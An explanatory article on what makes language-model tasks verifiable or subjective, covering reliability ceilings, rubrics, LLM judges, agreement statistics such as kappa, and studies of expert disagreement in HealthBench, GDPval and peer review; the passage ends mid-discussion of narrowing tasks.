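# Verifiable and Subjective Language-Model Tasks: How Success Criteria Affect Evaluation and Control

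## What makes a task verifiable or subjective

A language model is a computer program that produces text, including program code, in response to a written request. How the people who build and use such models can judge an output depends a great deal on the request. Suppose a manager asks a model to "correct every figure that differs from the attached table" in a draft of a quarterly report. Anyone can check the result by comparing each figure with the table, and everyone who does so carefully will reach the same verdict. If the manager instead asks the model to "make this report better", readers may disagree about whether it succeeded. Her editor may want a shorter report and her finance director may want more detail, without either being mistaken.

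Correcting the figures is a verifiable task because a stated procedure can determine whether the output succeeded, and it gives the same answer whoever runs it. Making the report better is a subjective task because competent judges with the same information can reasonably disagree about what a good output is. The document is the same in both cases, so much of the difference comes from the wording of the request. The request to correct the figures contains a success criterion, which is a stated condition that an output must meet to count as good. Task scoping means setting such criteria, along with the inputs, context and permitted outputs, before the work starts. It makes success clear to judge, but the criteria sometimes cover too little. For example, every figure can match the table even if the table is a year out of date.

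The distinction affects how developers test models, how they train them and how they work out what went wrong after a failure.

### Four properties that come apart

People who call a task verifiable may mean any of four things: that a right answer exists, that a proposed answer is easy to check, that experts agree about it, or that the experts' judgement is sound. Long division and most textbook examples have all four properties, which is probably why writers treat them as one. Many other tasks have only some of them.

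A question can have a right answer that is very hard to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by Jason Wei, gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in seconds, but researchers would need years to find out whether it would benefit the general population. Other questions are quick to settle by asking someone, but may have no right answer. A designer can ask a client which of two logos she prefers and find out at once, although there may be no fact about which logo is better. Specifying whose taste counts can give such a task a right answer. If the task is to draw a logo that this client likes, her reply settles whether the designer succeeded.

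Expert agreement is also distinct from having an explicit rule or a correct answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can judge some outputs easily without being able to specify what makes them correct. Nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, but hardly anyone could write down the rule they use. The paper also gives an example of experts agreeing on the wrong answer to a factual question. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

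Disagreement doesn't reliably show whether a question has a right answer. Two doctors may read the same scan differently, and a later test may show which of them was right. Editors may also disagree over whether a report should open with the result or the background, but no later test will settle that question.

By the definitions above, some tasks are neither verifiable nor subjective. The bus photograph has no stated procedure for checking answers, but competent judges agree about it. The diet example is verifiable, but checking every answer would be too expensive when training a model.

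### What makes checking easy

Wei argues that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and he lists five conditions that make it easier to train a model on a task. The first is that everyone agrees what good solutions are, which he calls "objective truth". The other four are that a checker needs only seconds per solution, can handle many solutions at once, gives results that closely track solution quality (which he calls low noise), and can rank solutions to one problem instead of only passing or failing them. Wei concedes that most benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, fail the ranking condition, but notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems still gives a graded score.

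Speed and scale concern the time and resources that checking takes, and low noise concerns the soundness of the check. "Objective truth" is a problem because the label refers to truth, while the explanation refers to agreement. The physicists of 1880 agreed with one another, but what they agreed on was not true. This difference may not matter much to someone who only needs an agreed target to train against, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to rely on the answer.

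Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, has a shorter list, which Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog. Karpathy asks whether a model can practise the task, which requires that it can start a fresh attempt, make many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. His conditions do not include truth or agreement. A task in which a program rewards reports for their number of semicolons would meet all three. The list is meant to predict what models will learn to do, so a task can be verifiable in Karpathy's sense without being worth learning.

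How much work checking takes depends partly on the task. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei observes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a marker can instantly check any proposed answer to a competition problem, and a programmer who has enough test cases can check a piece of code without reading it. Sometimes preparation only helps a little. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would speed up checking, but someone would still have to look up any name that was not on it. The table the manager attached is another example of preparation. Somebody compiled it, and without it the checker would have to go back to the accounts.

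A task that is easy to check can still be hard to do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats verifiability as separate from novelty, which is the share of decisions in a task that the model's prior knowledge does not cover. A new algorithm with a test suite is high on both. A routine standard report is low on both, because the model can already write it but a person has to read it to check it. Liang concludes that being able to recognise a correct output does not tell anyone what the correct output is. His framework is a stylised model, not a measurement, but this conclusion does not depend on it.

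### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI safety researchers often call tasks "crisp" or "fuzzy" instead. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. They describe crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, as having clear evaluation criteria, so that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as saying what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

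The word "may" matters there because their list of fuzzy tasks also includes identifying objects in images. Missing criteria and expert disagreement are separate conditions, and the bus photograph meets only the first. Bowkis and colleagues partly address this by also distinguishing fuzzy tasks that people judge well from hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They also warn that tasks that look crisp can involve many small judgement calls. For example, an AI agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

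Other writers use "fuzzy" more loosely. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described fuzzy tasks as ones that "might not have one crisp, correct answer", but he was discussing yes-or-no questions whose true answers are "out there somewhere" and out of reach. His examples include whether a statement is true, whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions, and which of two responses is better. The first two questions normally have answers, but the third may not. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, combines ill-defined objectives, subjectivity and variety among correct responses in one definition, while *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" to mean hard to evaluate.

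These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Someone can write down a missing criterion or fund an expensive check, but when competent people want different things, someone has to choose whose preference counts. A finding that models do badly on "fuzzy tasks" doesn't show which of these remedies would help.

### A ceiling on reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a paper of July 2026, tries to make the distinction exact with information theory. He describes a task by three random quantities: the prompt X, the target output Y, and the latent context C, which is everything relevant to the output that the prompt leaves out. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target before anyone reads the prompt. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one yes-or-no question with even odds, so eight equally likely outputs carry 3 bits.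 H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), or the number of bits that the prompt settles. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty that the prompt settles:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

No model of any size can do better than this. A model receives only the prompt, so it computes its output from the prompt, perhaps with some random numbers. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that computing on data cannot add information about something else. The output therefore carries at most I(X;Y) bits about the target.

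Majumdar then splits the latent context in two. Resolvable context, C_r, is information that exists and that someone could supply, such as a codebase or a fact in a database. Unresolvable context, C_u, has no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or on aesthetic judgements that nobody could specify even in principle. The shortfall from perfect reliability splits accordingly:

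1 − R* = I(C_r;Y|X) / H(Y) + I(C_u;Y|X,C_r) / H(Y)

He calls the first term the resolvable gap and the second the subjective gap.

Suppose the manager wants a title for her report, and there are eight equally likely candidates, one for each combination of three choices: short or long, "revenue" or "turnover", and plain or playful. Each choice is one bit. The prompt specifies a short title, which settles the first bit. The company's style guide, which the model has not seen, would settle the second, and the third is a matter of taste.

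| What the model has | Titles left | Bits settled | Ceiling R* | Best chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Prompt and style guide | 2 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The resolvable gap and the subjective gap both start at 1/3. Supplying the style guide closes the resolvable gap and raises the ceiling from 1/3 to 2/3, where it stays. Majumdar proves that, in general, extra context never lowers the ceiling and cannot raise it by more than the resolvable gap. He uses this to explain why giving a model retrieved documents, worked examples or access to tools helps. R* is a share of uncertainty, not a success rate, as the last column of the table shows.

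The split yields three kinds of task. Fully verifiable tasks, such as arithmetic or code with a complete specification, have no gap. Ideally verifiable tasks have only a resolvable gap. Majumdar's examples include factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, and medical diagnosis. Unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended advice, have a subjective gap. Correcting the report's figures is fully verifiable if the manager attached the table and ideally verifiable if the manager forgot. "Make this report better" has both kinds of gap. Some of what the model lacks is information, such as who will read the report and what they have to decide.

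The two gaps are harder to separate than the algebra suggests. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable, since the user could state them, and counts aesthetic judgement as unresolvable. Whether the choice between a plain and a playful title is resolvable depends on whether the task specifies a reader. If the title only has to please the manager, the choice is resolvable because the model can ask her.

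A bigger difficulty is that H(Y|X) can be high even when people agree on which outputs are correct. Thousands of different programs sort a list correctly, and nobody disputes that they do, but H(Y|X) measured on their raw text is large, which puts the ceiling well below 1. Majumdar recognizes this and says that the ceiling for code holds with respect to functional equivalence, which treats all programs that pass the same tests as one output. This works for code because a test suite determines which programs are equivalent. For a report, someone would have to judge which drafts are equally good, and the theory was supposed to explain that judgement.

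The formulas do not enforce the repair either. Suppose two editors would each accept only openings A and B, but one always writes A when working alone and the other always writes B. Taste then predicts the output, so the subjective gap is positive. A fixed checker that accepts only A and B would still be perfectly accurate for both editors, although Majumdar argues in an appendix that no fixed checker can be when the subjective gap is positive. His argument holds only if the *acceptable* outputs vary from judge to judge. He names this variation as the real source of the problem, but a positive subjective gap does not guarantee it. His proof about added context also assumes that prompt, context and taste together fully determine the output, so it cannot account for a writer who would have phrased something differently on another day unless the writer's taste had changed.

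The ceiling also doesn't measure whether the target is right. If Y is whatever the experts of the day would say, then unanimous experts produce a ceiling of 1 even if they are wrong, for example about whether the aether exists. The ceiling doesn't measure how much computation the task requires either, since an output can be fully determined by the input and still be intractable to compute, as Majumdar notes.

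He acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly, so he looks for indirect evidence in benchmarks where the top five models score almost the same, a sign that progress has stalled. Mathematics benchmarks with exact checks stall near the maximum score. Most writing benchmarks have top scores well below the maximum, and nearly all of those have stalled. This pattern fits his theory, but the support is fairly weak because the same pattern would appear if the graders of writing were too noisy or too severe to award full marks. The account seems most useful for asking how much of the uncertainty in a given task somebody could remove by supplying information. To measure subjectivity with it, someone must first decide which outputs count as equally good.

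### Checks, rubrics and judges

In practice, people make that decision with one of a few instruments. An automatic check is a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that accepts or rejects an output. MIT lecture slides on interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, set out three exact standards for a good check. Completeness means an honest prover can always get a correct claim accepted. Soundness means no prover has more than a small probability of getting an incorrect claim accepted. Efficiency means verifying takes less work than proving.

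Everyday checks often fall short of soundness and completeness. A script that compares the report's figures with the table might reject "4.2 million" because the table has 4,200,000, which is a failure of completeness. It might also miss a wrong number written out in words, which is a failure of soundness. The script would still make the same errors no matter who ran it.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for grading an output. For the manager's report, it might give three points for stating the main finding in the first paragraph, two for labelling the units in every table and one for staying under ten pages. A grader can count pages without judgement but needs it to recognise the main finding, so a rubric can contain verifiable parts without making the whole task verifiable. Another manager might also choose different weights. Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment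 is not solved* suggests that researchers could make progress measurable in some difficult areas of research by writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until it becomes hard to exploit.

The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's output. A test can also combine checks run by a program with a grader's judgment. *benchmarking real work* proposes that software engineers turn a job they have just finished into a test for AI agents, made up of a specification that a program can run and conditions for an LLM judge. The engineer still remembers the work well and can easily check the judge's verdicts.

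An LLM judge is a program, but it isn't an automatic check the way a test suite is. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judge models score the same response ten times with some randomness in their sampling. Even the most stable, which included the 70-billion-parameter models Qwen2.5 and Selene, gave their own most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent, and switching off the randomness would also make scores repeat more often, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

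### Measuring agreement

With more than one rater, the obvious statistic is raw agreement, the percentage of outputs on which they give the same verdict. It can be badly misleading when most outputs get the same verdict, because two raters who each pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither has read the outputs.

Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that their overall pass rates would produce if their verdicts were unrelated:

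κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If two raters each pass 90% of outputs, by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.82. If another two raters each pass half, p_e is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In this example, each pair agrees on 80 of 100 outputs.

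| | Each rater passes 90 | Each rater passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 40 |
| One passes, the other fails | 20 | 20 |
| Both fail | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6 |

The lenient raters each rejected ten outputs, with none in common. Given their pass rates, 80% is the lowest agreement they could have had. Their ratings may be good enough for someone who only wants the overall pass rate, since both raters put it at 90%, but they are useless for finding the bad outputs. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same kind of correction to larger groups of raters, graded scales and data with missing ratings. Neither statistic measures whether the raters are right, so raters who agree on a wrong answer, as the physicists of 1880 did, would score well on both.

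A low value is ambiguous too, because the rating form can lead raters who agree to give different answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies items for which more than one rating can be correct. It proves that making raters choose a single option loses information about which options they would accept, even if the raters make no errors. For example, two raters might both think that a borderline comment could fairly be labeled offensive or inoffensive. If they must pick one label and do so at random, then over many such comments they will agree about half the time, for a kappa of around zero. If they can tick every label they would accept, their answers will match on every comment.

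## Why experts disagree about the same output

Two experts may grade the same output differently for several reasons besides a badly designed rating form. Suppose the manager's editor and her finance director both grade a draft of the report against the criterion "states the main finding clearly", and only the editor passes it. Perhaps nobody told them who will read the report, which affects what counts as clear. The criterion may be vague, or the draft may be so borderline that a small difference in judgement changes the verdict. The two may want different things from a report. The finance director may be strict about everything he reads, or he may be inconsistent and pass the same draft tomorrow.

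These causes predict different patterns in a large set of ratings.

| Cause | What the ratings should show |
|---|---|
| Missing information | More disputes on requests that leave something out, and fewer once someone supplies it |
| Vague criterion | More disputes on some criteria than others, whatever the output |
| Borderline quality | Agreement on very good and very bad outputs, and splits in between |
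| Differing values | The same raters taking the same sides on one output after another |
| Lenient or strict raters | Some raters passing more of everything |
| Inconsistency | Raters contradicting their own earlier verdicts |

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, names some of the reasons judges disagree. Level noise is the difference between lenient and strict judges, and occasion noise is one judge's inconsistency over time. Pattern noise is variation in how particular judges react to particular cases, which can come from their values, their knowledge or what they happen to notice. To tell these apart, researchers need some people to grade the same output twice, which measures inconsistency, and the same people to grade many outputs in common, which shows whether some graders consistently side with each other.

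### Physicians grading medical answers

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied why physicians disagree when grading responses in HealthBench, a large test of how well language models answer health questions. Each case has a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and physicians mark whether the response meets the criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, using 34 criteria. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each pass 77% of responses would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so these rates correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

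The study first examines the physicians' labels, which are either "met" or "not met". It divides their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, among the physician, the criterion and everything else. The physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. Differences in how strictly physicians grade therefore explain little of it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

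Only part of the 81.8% is disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the figure as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but their model has no term for the individual case, so the leftover share also includes differences between responses that every physician recognised. If one response tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, their labels will differ even when the physicians agree. The study's other figures allow a rough estimate of this component. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the probability that two graders disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up around 60% of the variance, and agreed differences between responses judged on the same criterion probably make up a little over a fifth.

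Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled what predicts whether a case is disputed. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more disputes than factual ones, but the wording and length measures together explained about 1%. That test was somewhat imprecise, because the three language models that sorted the criteria into types agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43). Medical specialty was no better a predictor, since none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly.

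Borderline quality is a better-supported explanation for disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 38.5% of cases where the response had a pass rate below one half, and in 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%. Part of this gap is built in, because the pass rate is calculated from the same grades as the disagreements, and physicians can't disagree about a response they all pass. When each case's own grades were left out of the pass rate, the relationship remained but explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

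It is hard to tell from the data how much physicians' values or inconsistency contribute to disagreement. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most disputes are one against one, with no majority and no visible groups of like-minded physicians. No physician graded the same case twice. In an earlier study, pathologists who re-read biopsies showing atypia (abnormal cells that aren't clearly cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite this study and suggest that inconsistency might make up 20–40% of the leftover variance in HealthBench, but this is an extrapolation from pathology.

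### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns 8,526 cases whose prompts physicians had labeled in a separate group process. The labels showed whether a prompt involved no uncertainty, only genuine medical uncertainty, or some uncertainty that more information could remove, for example because of missing context or ambiguous phrasing.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute | Odds ratio |
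|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 0.15 | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 0.39 | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute are the probability that one occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. For prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, the odds are 28.0 / 72.0, or 0.39. That is 2.55 times the odds for other prompts (the odds ratio), although disputes are only about 2.1 times as common, at 28.0% versus 13.2%.

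An effect this large can still explain very little of the variation in which cases are disputed. Across all three groups, 19% of cases are disputed. Knowing a prompt's label changes the forecast from 19% to either 13% or 28%, but most cases in every group are undisputed, so agreement is the best prediction for any individual case with or without the label. The average squared change in the forecast is about 0.005 and the variance of the outcome is about 0.155, so the labels explain roughly 3% of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas get 3.4% from a related measure, pseudo R². They add that the labels describe whole prompts, while disputes also vary with the response and the criterion.

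This is an association, because nobody rewrote the prompts to see whether disagreement fell. The labels came from a separate process, so physicians didn't call a prompt ambiguous because they had just disagreed about it, but the groups may also differ in other ways. If graders applied different criteria to underspecified prompts, such as whether the response asked the right follow-up question, those criteria could explain part of the gap. A second set of labels shows the same pattern, with disputes in 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases that had it, but this comparison has the same weakness.

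It is more surprising that medical uncertainty had no clear effect. The 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect is possible and a large one is unlikely. The lack of a clear effect may be because physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that the response should have said the evidence was mixed. The finding doesn't apply to matters of taste, such as how a report should open, which no new evidence would settle.

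### Professionals comparing finished work

Physicians in HealthBench judged one criterion at a time, whereas professionals in OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) judged whole pieces of work. GDPval covers 44 occupations, from nursing to commercial property, and its 1,320 tasks come from people with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and results in a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar file.

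For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation were given the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took an average of over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because some models' outputs had recognisable patterns, and Grok's occasionally included its name.

Pairs of experts who compared the same work averaged 71% agreement by an unusual measure. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the distance between two graders' verdicts, so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. The figure is not corrected for chance, and two graders who picked the winner by coin toss would average 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the usual agreement statistics fit ordered scores less well, although Krippendorff's alpha can handle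 them.

Missing context is unlikely to explain most of these disagreements, because experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Some disagreements probably arise because the model's work and the professional's are close in quality. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's, so it may well fall as models improve. Taste may matter too, since the experts often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. When other experts re-examined tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings.

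OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time on the same measure. It agreed with them less often on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because language models tend to rate their own output more highly.

In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 won fewer comparisons with the shorter prompts and struggled to work out the missing context. This shows that context helps the model do the work. The experiment did not measure whether the experts disagreed more about the results, so it can't confirm the HealthBench association.

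The scores from this test and the way they are calculated have both changed since 2025. In the original comparisons, expert graders judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's. Current scores come from GDPval-AA, an adaptation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the firm had an AI judge, then Gemini 3 Pro, compare the work of two models, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

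On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 25 points either way, so their order is uncertain. By the standard Elo formula, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis re-anchored the scale in September, so older ratings aren't comparable, including the 1932 it gave Claude Fable 5 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that is stronger overall can also do worse on this test. Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra scored higher on the firm's general index.

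No human professional grades or competes in GDPval-AA. Its ratings show which models an AI judge prefers, and they can't be converted into the share of tasks on which experts would prefer a model's work to a person's.

### Agreement in other fields

Conference peer review offers an unusually direct test of whether experts agree, because NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two independent committees. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 (25.9%) and on 203 of 882 in 2021 (23.0%). Because most papers are rejected, the committees would often agree by chance. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common, compared with about 46 if they had chosen at random. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.34, and each committee rejected roughly half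 the papers the other accepted.

Reviewers with identical standards may still reach different verdicts, partly because they notice different issues. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the 2021 reviews into individual claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would eventually raise. Only about a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. Some criticisms were also wrong. A language model judged that the paper clearly refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms, but it used the final version of each paper, which authors may have corrected after the review.

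Published figures for agreement on creative writing vary widely. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.41 for experts applying a set of creativity tests to stories, with individual tests ranging from 0.27 to 0.66. It also reports an alpha of 0.72 for a scale of psychological depth. In *RAVEL* (2026), people with writing expertise reached a kappa of 0.71 when scoring texts by nine language models. Their agreement may be high partly because each person scored all nine texts for an instruction, which makes differences easier to see. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) reports intraclass correlations, another agreement statistic, from 0.36 for whether a story was logical to 0.67 for whether it was rational. These figures are for the averaged scores of three raters, so two individual raters would agree less.

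*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compiles agreement figures from earlier research. A language-model agent searched for the figures, which were then checked in a second pass. In the paper's tables, alpha for agreement on an argument's effectiveness is at most 0.22, and kappa for ratings of argument quality in public comments is between 0.14 and 0.20.

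| Field | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether a response meets a criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas) | κ ≈ 0.37 |
| Peer review | Accept or reject, by committee (Huang) | κ ≈ 0.34 |
| Peer review | Manuscripts, by individual reviewer, mean of 48 studies (Spangher and colleagues) | κ = 0.17 |
| Creative writing | Fourteen pass-or-fail tests of craft (Spangher and colleagues) | κ = 0.27 to 0.66 |
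| Creative writing | Texts by nine models (*RAVEL*) | κ = 0.71 |
| Argument | Effectiveness (Spangher and colleagues) | α ≤ 0.22 |
| Humour | Originality of jokes, rated by comedians (Spangher and colleagues) | κ = 0.19 |
| Humour | Whether a television scene contains parody (Spangher and colleagues) | α = 0.82 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the fields, because the statistics differ and each depends on how varied the material was and how much training the raters had. Agreement also depends heavily on the question, as the two rows on humour show. Trained coders with a fixed list of categories can agree on whether a scene is a parody, but comedians mostly disagree about how original a joke is. Spangher and colleagues observe that the high values come almost entirely from trained coders who work from such a list.

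Agreement varies widely even within one family of tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared individual raters with the pooled verdict on a collection of language datasets. Agreement ranged from 0.27 for judging the safety of chatbot conversations to 1.0 for identifying which reasoning strategy a text uses.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

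People who build tests usually need one label per output, so they have to decide how to handle disagreement between experts. One view is that the disagreement is measurement error. This view is strongest for decisions that shouldn't depend on who is judging. An author can fairly complain if one committee rejects a paper that another accepts, and so can a patient whose diagnosis changes when the same pathologist looks again. Some disagreements also come from factual mistakes rather than different values, as when a reviewer criticises a paper for omitting an experiment that it contains.

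If experts disagree because of independent errors, averaging their scores removes much of the error. Using a statistical model of nine years of scores at the ICLR conference, Huang estimates that a paper's quality accounts for 38–58% of the variance in a single reviewer's score. If this share is ρ and the rest is independent error, quality accounts for kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) of the variance in the average of k scores, or 71–85% for four reviewers. The true figures are probably lower, because reviewers see one another's comments before settling their scores, and the model attributes the resulting agreement to quality.

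Agreement among evaluators doesn't make their verdict right. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than human committees in deciding which papers to accept, but their decisions can still be wrong. Similarly, checklists or narrower questions may help people agree without making their verdict correct.

The other view is that disagreement gives information about the task. Borgohain and Mariathas trace this view through research on labelling, including work by Aroyo and Welty, Plank, and Basile and colleagues. Its strongest argument is that a majority label discards how the experts split. Suppose three out of five physicians say that a response meets a criterion and two say it doesn't. A model that sides with the two gets the same mark as it would for contradicting five physicians who all agreed, so the score can't separate a contested answer from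 a plainly wrong one. Disagreement also helps to locate faults in the test. The majority labels alone wouldn't show the gap between 13% and 28% in HealthBench, and that gap suggests which prompts to rewrite.

When people want different things, the average of their preferences may suit nobody. If half the readers of a report want two pages and half want ten, the average is six. Adding raters would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make six pages a better target. For such tasks, it makes more sense to report the two groups separately or openly choose one, and some researchers fit models to individual experts for this reason.

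Whether a disagreement is worth keeping therefore depends largely on whether it is stable. A dissenting physician's verdict is worth keeping if she gives it again a month later, with a reason that colleagues recognise as legitimate, but it was noise if she reverses it without knowing why. HealthBench has no repeated judgements by the same physician, so nobody can tell how much of its 22.5% disagreement is stable and how much is noise. Until someone collects them, storing every rater's verdict seems safer than storing only the majority's, because a team can work out the majority later but can't recover the individual verdicts from it.

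## How narrowing a task changes expert agreement

Test designers can also raise measured agreement by supplying missing context, narrowing the question, rewriting the criteria, or discarding cases on which experts disagreed. Context helps experts judge an output against the same needs, a narrower question gives them less to disagree about, and new criteria change the standard they apply. Discarding disputed cases raises the agreement rate without changing any expert's judgment. If two lawyers agree on 70 of 100 contract clauses and the test designer drops 20 of the 30 they dispute, their agreement rate rises from 70% to 87.5%.

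Suppose a hospital is about to buy scheduling software on the supplier's standard terms, and its manager asks a model to "review this contract". Because the request is completely open, one lawyer might want the review to mark every one-sided clause, while another might want a paragraph on whether to sign, so they could grade the same review very differently.

Few experiments have changed the wording of a task and measured whether people then agreed more. Most researchers change only the instructions they give to language models, so there is little evidence about human experts.

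### Supplying context

The manager could add that the hospital is the buyer, that it will store patient records in the software, and that it can accept ordinary commercial risks but not an uninsured data breach. Both lawyers could then judge the review against the same needs. If these facts are right, the narrower task stays close to the hospital's original goal. But the lawyers may pay less attention to a risk the manager didn't think of, such as the cost of moving to another supplier.

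HealthBench showed only that underspecified prompts had 2.55 times the odds of a dispute. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested the effect of adding context by generating follow-up questions and answers about what the user wanted from a vague request, then showing them to evaluators. The added context could raise agreement between evaluators, and it also substantially changed how often each model won. The change in win rates suggests that context does more than remove noise. Evaluators without it have to imagine a user, and they may imagine one who would prefer a different answer. Generated context raises the same concern, since evaluators can agree about what an invented user needs without learning what the real one needed.

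### Narrowing the question

Suppose clause 9 of the contract limits the supplier's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. The manager could ask only "what risks does clause 9 create for us?" The lawyers would then have one clause to consider, but the hospital would no longer get a review of the whole contract. A later clause might remove the limit, and nobody will notice if the contract has no clause about returning the patient records.

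*ContractEval* (2025) narrows contract review in a similar way by testing whether models can find clauses in 41 categories of legal risk. Law firms often give junior assistants this kind of work as a first step, but someone still has to decide what the clauses mean for the client.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), one of the few randomised experiments with human experts, found that narrowing a task can also lower agreement. Six physicians rated answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had three answers, one by a physician and two by language models, and three of the six physicians rated each answer. They sometimes rated whole answers and sometimes single sentences shown in the context of the answer.

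| What the physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from scoring the sentence ratings in two ways, separately or combined into a verdict on the answer. The statistic is Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing by chance would use every option equally often. With three options, chance agreement is one third, so a kappa of 0.74 means raters agreed about 83% of the time and 0.90 means about 93%. Unlike Cohen's kappa, Randolph's does not correct for the extra chance agreement that arises when raters pass nearly everything, which may explain some of the gain on correctness.

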